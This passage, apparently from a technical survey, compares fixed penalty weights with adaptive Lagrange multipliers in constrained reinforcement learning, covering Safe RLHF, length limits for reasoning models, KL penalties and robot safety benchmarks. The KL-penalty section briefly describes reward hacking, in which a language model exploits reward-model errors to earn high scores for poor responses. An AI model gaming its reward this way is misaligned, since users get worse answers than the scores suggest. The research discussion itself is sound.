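When a constraint serves only to stabilize learning, researchers can therefore judge its weight by return alone. The return is usually almost flat near the best weight, so a small error in the weight has little effect. In the PPO table, raising β from 1 to 10 never changed the score by more than 0.03. A small error matters more with a real cost limit, because a weight that is slightly too small can make the policy violate the limit.

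Controlling such a quantity precisely does not help if the target is poor. Adaptive PPO with a target of 0.003 scored 0.68, lower than PPO with three of the four fixed weights. A tuned fixed weight is less risky here than in a safety problem, although training can still collapse if the weight is far too small, as it did in the run without any limit.

### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

A limit on harmful answers from a language model is closer to a real constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives positive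 scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

They then trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The multiplier followed the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where α is now a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. For comparison, they trained models on reward minus a fixed weight times cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those of the original Alpaca-7B.

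Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but these models improved less than the one with the adaptive multiplier. The sweep covers a wide range, so the adaptive multiplier's advantage is not simply the result of one badly chosen weight.

Everett's theorem would rule out such an advantage if the fixed-weight runs had produced the best model for their weight. The advantage may have arisen because training worked less well in these runs, as on Button and Push, or because GPT-4's judgments differed from the reward and cost models' scores.

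Another possible explanation is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Safe RLHF divides reward minus λ times cost by 1 + λ before adding this penalty. The formula given for the fixed weights has no divisor that grows with the weight, so a weight of 100 would make the penalty about 50 times weaker relative to the rest of the objective than in Safe RLHF with the same multiplier. The two methods agree at a weight of 1, so this difference would explain the poor results at large weights better than the gap at moderate ones.

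The share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of Safe RLHF. The comparison with fixed weights covered only the first round, and later rounds added new prompts and human judgements, so this drop does not measure the benefit of adapting the penalty weight.

The adaptive method also required manual choices. Dai and colleagues used a cost limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and also changed the multiplier's starting value and step size. A cost of zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses, but the limit applied to the average cost, so very safe responses could offset harmful ones. The limit of −3 leaves more margin, but it is a score on a learned scale and does not set a maximum number of harmful responses.

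### A fixed penalty on unsafe responses

More recent work differs on whether safety training needs an adaptive multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but changes the update rules to achieve last-iterate convergence. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) drop the multiplier updates and use an exact penalty with a fixed κ.

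According to their theorem, the best model for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if κ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. This is because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in reward. But if rewards range from −R_max to R_max, the possible gain is 2R_max, so this argument requires κ to be at least 2R_max/ε. With rewards between −5 and 5 and an ε of 0.1, κ would have to be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed value in practice.

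Human judges preferred the resulting model's responses to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the study also replaced the cost model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

The new cost model may well have mattered more. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one reply suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the new one rated it 0.05. With Safe RLHF's cost model, even a perfectly tuned multiplier would have discouraged such replies, because it enforces a limit on whatever the cost model measures.

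Huang and colleagues instead calculated a fixed safety multiplier before training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same idea without retraining the language model. It finds the multiplier λ by a one-dimensional minimisation, then steers the model towards responses for which reward minus λ times cost is high.

### Length limits for reasoning models

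Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, trained two such models on mathematics problems with a target length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The penalty is

λ max(0, L/L_t − 1),

where L is the length of the response and L_t the target. With λ = 0.1, a correct answer of twice the target length earns 0.9. The program never lets the reward fall below −1, so in effect only correct answers lose reward for being too long.

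They compared a constant λ with one updated by dual ascent on the average length. The fixed weight was 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger, and the adaptive weight started from the same value. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of competition problems.

| Model and target | Original model | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4k tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
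| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12k tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8k tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The adaptive weight gave shorter responses and higher accuracy in the first two settings, and the results were nearly equal in the third. On general science and knowledge questions, the larger model with the 12k target was slightly more accurate with the fixed weight (71.2%) than with the adaptive weight (70.4%).

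Each comparison used only one fixed weight, so the experiment doesn't show what a tuned weight could do. In the 4k run, the adaptive weight rose until about step 150 and had fallen almost to zero by step 450. A fixed weight above 0.1 might have shortened the responses as much as the adaptive weight did. The adaptive method did receive some tuning, since its step size was ten times larger for the 8k target than for the other two.

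None of the models met its target on the competition problems. On the training problems, the smaller model's answers ended at about 2,000 tokens, half its limit, and did not get longer again when the penalty faded. A model that meets an average limit on one set of problems may therefore still exceed it on harder ones.

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger fixed baseline. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about videos, with separate rewards for format, accuracy and brevity. The best fixed weights they found were 1, 2 and 1. The adaptive version kept the format and accuracy weights and adjusted the brevity weight to meet a length budget. The first two rows below give the share of events that the model located with at least 50% overlap, and the third gives accuracy on general questions. All results are averages over three seeds.

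| Benchmark | Best fixed weights | Adaptive weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Charades-TimeLens | 42.9%, 931 tokens | 40.2%, 556 tokens |
| ActivityNet-Captions | 44.0%, 2,013 tokens | 42.2%, 1,212 tokens |
| VideoMME | 68.0%, 4,310 tokens | 65.7%, 3,806 tokens |

The fixed weights scored higher on eight of the nine accuracy measures and tied on the other, but their responses were longer on every benchmark. The two methods trade accuracy against length differently, so neither is strictly better. If 556 tokens is a hard limit, the fixed-weight model violates it on Charades-TimeLens, but its extra accuracy may justify the longer responses if the developer merely prefers short answers. A fairer test of adaptation would compare it with a larger fixed weight on brevity that produces responses of the same length.

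Li, Guo and colleagues also tested their own method, GRAB, which calculates new weights for each group of responses to the same prompt. At nearly the same length as the adaptive version, it was more accurate on all nine measures. They argue that the right trade-off between accuracy and length differs between prompts. But when the limit is on average length, the penalty per token should in theory be the same for every prompt, because otherwise moving tokens to the prompts where they help most would raise accuracy. The gain may therefore come from a clearer learning signal.

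The form of the penalty can matter more than whether its weight adapts. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that adding a separate length term to the reward fails at every weight tried, because the model can earn that term with short responses that do not solve the task. It instead multiplies the task reward by a length score, so a response with no task reward gains nothing from being short. LEASH avoids the same problem by penalising only correct answers.

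A developer may also care more about accuracy than about any particular length. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the length penalty while accuracy stays above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy drops. Accuracy is then the constraint, and the responses become as short as possible while still meeting it.

### Distance from the original language model

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty too, but for a different purpose than PPO's. It measures the distance from a fixed reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning, rather than from the policy before the latest update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which a language model could otherwise exploit to get high scores for poor responses. Users don't care about the divergence itself, but they get worse responses if the penalty is too weak. Developers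 can't detect this from the reward score, so they need another measure of quality to choose the weight.

Changing this weight during training can help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested dividing the initial weight by the number of the training round. This schedule clearly improved on a constant weight, but periodically replacing the reference model with a newer one worked better. The schedule is not a Lagrange multiplier because it doesn't depend on the measured divergence.

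Small differences between weights are hard to interpret. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL weight and found that models that had moved further from the reference did not consistently earn higher rewards, which it attributes to noise in training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that one weight may not suit every training example, and adjusts the weight for each one.

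The best penalty weight is sometimes zero. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model that began to produce repetitive nonsense while being trained to write programs for graphics processors. A KL weight of 0.001 made the reward level off early. The researchers removed the penalty and limited the size of the gradients instead, which kept training stable. They could remove the penalty because they wanted working programs and had no requirement on the divergence.

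## Which approach suits an unknown or changing trade-off

A designer may know how much harm each unit of a cost does, which a fixed weight expresses, or how much of the cost is acceptable, which a limit expresses.

### Knowing the price or knowing the limit

Suppose the hazards are patches of rough ground, and each step on one causes tyre wear equivalent to losing 0.2 units of reward. In the three-policy example, A is then worth 2 after wear, M is worth 7 − 0.2 × 10 = 5, and B is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. Training with a fixed weight of 0.2 finds M, and nobody has to search for the weight because the tyre wear determines it.

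A cost limit would distort this problem. With a limit of 20, the best allowed policy follows B in a third of episodes. Its return is 8, but it causes 4 units of wear, so it is worth 4, less than M. With a limit of 5, the best allowed policy splits its episodes equally between A and M and is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Only a limit of exactly 10 produces M. A limit treats cost below it as harmless and cost above it as unacceptable, but tyre wear is neither. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a constraint can draw a sharper boundary than the problem warrants, for example when the cost is only a proxy and has no clear threshold.

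Now suppose the hazards are areas where people work, and the site's rules allow the robot at most 10 steps per episode in them. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.5 would produce M, but the rules don't include one, so training has to find it. The collision fine in OpenAI's self-driving car example is also this kind of weight, since it serves only to produce an acceptable collision rate. If the fine were the actual repair bill and the designer cared about nothing else, it should stay fixed.

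Both approaches need a cost function that measures the right thing. Critics object that constrained reinforcement learning therefore only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a designer can learn cost functions from human judgements, just like rewards, and conjecture that cost functions transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people still applies when the product being assembled changes, while a reward for assembling the old product is of little use for the new one. This supports keeping cost separate from reward, which a designer can also do with a fixed weight.

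### Checking a limit

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes developers more accountable. They give the example of a classifier that must treat two groups equally. A developer who enforces this with a fixed weight can lower the weight slightly to gain accuracy, and the change looks like ordinary tuning. If the developer then reports only accuracy, nobody learns how large the gap between the groups has become. With a stated limit, others can test whether the classifier meets it, and a developer who relaxes it must visibly change the specification.

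This is a stronger argument for stating a limit than for adapting the weight. Accountability depends on publishing the limit and measuring the final policy against it. A team can do both with fixed weights, by measuring the constraint cost of each trained policy and rejecting those that exceed the limit. Using an adaptive multiplier doesn't ensure accountability, since a team can still quietly raise the limit in a configuration file.

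Ramirez and colleagues concede that fixed penalties fit into standard training programs without extra machinery, and that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or even diverge, especially when it relies on noisy estimates of the constraint, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. They reply that an adequate trade-off is not enough when a requirement is non-negotiable, and that penalties have the same trouble with noise and new data. That reply is fair, but it also means that meeting a limit in training is weak evidence that a robot will meet it after its surroundings change.

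### How a good weight goes stale

Suppose an engineer training a robot with a limit of 10 finds that a penalty weight of 0.15 works. Later the rewards double, and the engineer retrains the robot with the same weight.

| Policy | Expected cost | Score with original rewards | Score with doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| M | 10 | **5.5** | 12.5 |
| B | 40 | 4 | **14** |

Training now produces B, whose cost is four times the limit. M is still the constrained optimum, but training now produces it when the penalty weight is between 0.2 and 1, rather than between 0.1 and 0.5 as before.

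Whether B is a mistake depends on where the weight came from. If each unsafe step really does 0.15 units of harm and deliveries have become twice as valuable, the robot should take more risks, so B is the right policy. If the engineer chose 0.15 only because it met the limit, B is a mistake because the robot now exceeds that limit. If only the units of reward have changed, the weight must be converted to the new units, even if it measures actual harm.

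Dual ascent corrects the weight without a new search. If the multiplier starts at 0.15, B exceeds the limit by 30 and the multiplier rises by 30η per round. With η = 0.002, it reaches 0.21 after one round, and training returns to M. With η = 0.0005, it takes four rounds to reach 0.21, and the cost stays at 40 during those rounds.

The violations are unavoidable because the multiplier rises only when the constraint is violated. To raise it by Δλ, dual ascent needs violations that add up to at least Δλ/η. Here that is 0.05/0.0005 = 100 units, and the violations over the four rounds total 120. If the rewards had grown tenfold, the multiplier would have to pass 1, which would take 57 rounds at the same step size. All this assumes that training finds the best policy in every round. A neural network takes time to change its behaviour, which adds further violations.

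A multiplier that is too high can take longer to correct than one that is too low. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the multiplier falls by at most ηd per round, which is 0.005 for a limit of d = 10 and η = 0.0005. Under B it rises three times as fast as that. With a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall, so if it overshoots, it stays too high for the rest of training.

An engineer who expects some change can also choose a fixed weight with a margin. A weight of 0.45 selects M with the original rewards and keeps selecting it, without violations, until the rewards have grown 4.5-fold. But if the rewards fell by more than 10%, the robot would switch to A. The margin exists only because M is at a corner of the frontier; on a smooth frontier, any change in the rewards would change the cost.

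A change in the environment can make a fixed weight unsuitable even if the rewards stay the same. If hazards become twice as common, so that M's cost rises to 20 and B's to 80, a weight of 0.15 still selects M, but M now exceeds the limit.

### Removing the effect of reward units

Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant ρ leaves the constrained optimum unchanged but multiplies the optimal multiplier λ* by ρ. When they made the rewards in their navigation task ten times larger, the multiplier had not reached its full value by the end of training. Their rescaling of the cost gradient corrects for this. It also makes 1 an obvious starting value for the multiplier, because reward and cost then have equal influence on the update.

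The same correction can stop larger rewards from weakening a fixed penalty weight. When rewards double, the reward gradient doubles, so the correction makes a weight of 0.15 act like 0.3. In the three-policy example, M then scores 14 − 3 = 11 and B scores 20 − 12 = 8, so training still selects M. But a designer who knows the true harm per unit should not use this correction, because it would increase the penalty per unit of harm whenever deliveries became more valuable.

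### How much the right weight varies

The best penalty weight depends on more than the units of reward. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues used the same robot and cost limit for all four tasks, and λ* still differed from task to task. It increased with task difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button, then dropped for Push, which they consider the hardest. An engineer who extrapolated from the first three tasks would therefore have set the weight too high for Push.

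Spoor and colleagues suggested that the right weights might agree better across tasks if the gradients were rescaled. The revised version used rescaled gradients, but λ* still varied widely between tasks and also depended on the cost limit.

The right weight depends on the limit because λ* is the slope of the frontier at that limit. On the frontier from the oscillation example, 0.4c − 0.004c², the slope at a limit d is 0.4 − 0.008d, so the right weight is 0.32 for a limit of 10, 0.2 for a limit of 25 and 0.08 for a limit of 40. If a regulator tightens the limit from 25 to 10, an engineer using a fixed weight has to search for a new weight, while one using an adaptive multiplier changes the limit in the algorithm and retrains.

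Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits transfer between tasks more naturally than weights because limits are in the units of the cost. A limit does keep its meaning across tasks, but the same number may not suit all of them. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is twice as strict when episodes are twice as long, and in a crowded room it may leave a robot no useful way to move.

### One policy for many weights

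If the right weight depends on the robot's surroundings, an engineer can wait to choose it until the robot is deployed. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy network that takes the multiplier λ as an input. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn λ, and the network learns to maximise (r − λc)/(1 + λ). One training run therefore produces policies ranging from very cautious to very fast.

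A second network predicts the cost for each multiplier, and the program uses these predictions to find the multiplier that meets a given limit. It can use binary search because the cost of the best policy never rises with the weight. To see why, take two weights λ < λ′ with best policies π and π′. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≥ J_R(π′) − λJ_C(π′)

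J_R(π′) − λ′J_C(π′) ≥ J_R(π) − λ′J_C(π)

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves (λ′ − λ)(J_C(π) − J_C(π′)) ≥ 0, so π′ costs no more than π.

The method resembles the multiplier-augmented policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, but it chooses the multiplier from predicted costs instead of measured ones, so it can react before any violation occurs. But a wrong prediction leads to a wrong multiplier, and no later measurement corrects it.

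Lee and colleagues trained a robot among eight hazards and tested it among four and among twelve. They compared two ways of predicting the cost, one using states stored during training and the other using states the robot had just visited. Only the second reflects the new surroundings. Among twelve hazards, using recent states reduced the cost from 36.6 to 33.2 and the return from 13.4 to 11.1. Among four, it raised the return from 24.2 to 25.8 and the cost from 12.4 to 17.2. Both changes are in the right direction but small. The cost was still nearly twice as high in the crowded layout, so the search did not hold it at one limit.

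They also trained agents in simulation for a wheeled robot called Jackal, then tested them without further training. The table gives reward, then cost.

| Method | Simulation, no pedestrians | Simulation, four pedestrians | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with PI control | 24.5, 19.8 | 22.3, 83.8 | 26.1, 27.6 |
| CPO | 22.6, 18.4 | 20.8, 81.4 | 22.8, 27.5 |
| OffTRC, which restricts policy updates | 22.9, 12.0 | 19.8, 69.8 | 27.4, 17.6 |
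| One policy for many weights | 21.0, 16.1 | 17.9, 68.4 | 25.0, 3.7 |

On the real robot, the adaptable policy's cost was about a fifth of the lowest cost among the other methods, with a similar reward. Its results were weaker in simulation, where adding pedestrians multiplied its cost by 4.2. The cost of the agent with PI control, whose multiplier no longer changed, rose by the same factor. OffTRC earned more reward than the adaptable policy in both simulated settings, and its cost was lower without pedestrians and slightly higher with them.

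The method gets this flexibility by drawing multipliers at random during training, so it keeps running unsafe policies even late in training. This makes it a poor choice for a robot that learns in the real world. In the button-pressing task, one of the four Safety Gym tasks, its policies were also less safe and less efficient than those of the other methods. Lee and colleagues tested only one constraint.

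### Updating the multiplier after deployment

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests A-Lag, which updates a multiplier from measured costs while the agent is in use. The agent's network does not change after training. The agent adapts to a new task by taking as input its earlier episodes, the reward it should aim for, and its remaining cost budget.

A-Lag adds a second output to the network, which predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a. The multiplier then makes costly actions less likely:

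π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λĉ(a)),

where π(a) is the original probability of the action, and the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 2. The probability of the costly action falls from 50% to 35% at λ = 0.3, and to 12% at λ = 1.

The multiplier starts at zero in every new task. After each episode the program applies

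λ ← λ + η(G − B)/B_max

and keeps the result between zero and an upper bound. G is the cost of the episode, B is the budget for this task and B_max is the largest budget in the experiment. For a simulated cheetah, η was 10 and B_max was 15, so an episode that cost 15 on a budget of 9 raised the multiplier by 4.

The tests covered five environments. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with a hidden speed limit. Unlike the training tasks, the test tasks had goals and hazards that tended to be near the edge instead of the centre, or had new speed limits. The agent had 10 to 50 episodes in each task.

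The experiment compared A-Lag with the same network under a fixed multiplier. The fixed multiplier for each environment was the value under which the network went over budget least often on training tasks without clearly reducing the return. In CarGoal no value met this condition, so the closest was used. Each cell below gives the result for the fixed multiplier, then for the adaptive one. Excess cost is the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

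| Environment and fixed value | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom, 0.3 | 0.831, 0.832 | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% | 0.46, 0.39 |
| PointGoal, 1 | 0.150, 0.164 | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% | 4.43, 3.88 |
| CarGoal, 0.3 | 0.484, 0.461 | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% | 5.06, 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.3 | 220.8, 218.5 | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% | 2.25, 1.99 |
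| Ant, 10 | 274.4, 286.4 | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% | 1.78, 2.23 |

The adaptive multiplier had a 1% to 11% lower mean cost than the fixed penalty weight in four of the five environments. The share of episodes over budget never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points between the two methods. In Ant, the adaptive multiplier gave a 4% higher return at a 17% higher cost.

The two methods differ in the size of the penalty as well as in whether it responds to cost. On training tasks, the average adaptive multiplier peaked above the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, close to it in DarkRoom and below it in Ant. Compared with the fixed penalty, the adaptive one led to lower cost in the first three environments, almost equal cost in DarkRoom and higher cost in Ant. The size of the penalty alone might therefore explain most of the differences in the table. A fixed multiplier equal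 to the adaptive one's average would separate the two effects, but the experiments did not include one.

DarkRoom comes closest to such a test. Excess cost there was 15% lower with the adaptive multiplier than with the fixed one, while return and mean cost were nearly the same. Feedback could explain this difference because budgets ranged from 1 to 15. A fixed multiplier applies the same penalty to all of them, while an adaptive one rises mainly when the budget is too tight for the agent's current behaviour.

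Another weakness appeared in Ant, where A-Lag reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% with no multiplier to 18.4%, but raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08. Episodes that went over budget exceeded it by about 12 on average, compared with about 7 without the multiplier. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can favour an action with a low predicted cost that leads to high costs later. The accompanying theorem shows only that, for a given history, a larger multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action, which does not guarantee a lower cost over the whole episode.

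In a sweep of fixed multipliers on training tasks in PointGoal and CarGoal, larger values sometimes led to more episodes over budget. Dual ascent relies on cost falling as the multiplier rises. When cost does not fall, each violation still raises the multiplier, which can make the next violation more likely.

### When adaptation cannot correct the weight

An adaptive multiplier can only enforce a limit on the measured cost. A simulator records every unsafe contact, but a real robot's sensors may miss some. If they record only half, dual ascent with a limit of 10 lets the true cost rise to 20. A fixed weight can be less sensitive to this error. With half the cost missing, a weight of 0.3 acts like 0.15, which still selects M in the three-policy example.

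Adaptive multipliers also take time to adjust. A-Lag changes its multiplier only between episodes, and its first episode in each task has no penalty from the multiplier. This is acceptable for tyre wear but not for an accident that must never happen. The delay also causes problems when conditions change often. If a warehouse is crowded every other day and the multiplier needs two days to settle, it will tend to be too low on crowded days and too high on quiet ones. The average cost may still meet the limit, but only because quiet days offset the violations on crowded ones.

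The limit must also be achievable. If no available policy can meet it, the multiplier keeps rising and can stay high after the problem ends. With a limit of 10 and η = 0.0005, 100 rounds at a cost of 40 raise the multiplier by 1.5. Once conditions return to normal, the multiplier takes 300 rounds to fall back if the robot incurs no cost, and longer otherwise. An upper bound like A-Lag's shortens the recovery, but a multiplier at its bound can't rise in response to further violations.

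Most of the adaptive agents in the benchmarks stop adapting when training ends, because the multiplier no longer influences the saved policy. If hazards then become twice as common, a saved copy of M incurs a cost of 20, whether training found it with a fixed weight or an adaptive one. Correcting this requires more training, a policy that accepts a multiplier as input, or an adjustment to the policy's actions, as in A-Lag.

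If none of these is possible, the engineer can train with a stricter limit. A limit of 5 leaves room for hazards to double, but the best policy under this limit follows A in half its episodes. Until the hazards increase, the robot earns a return of 4.5 instead of 7.
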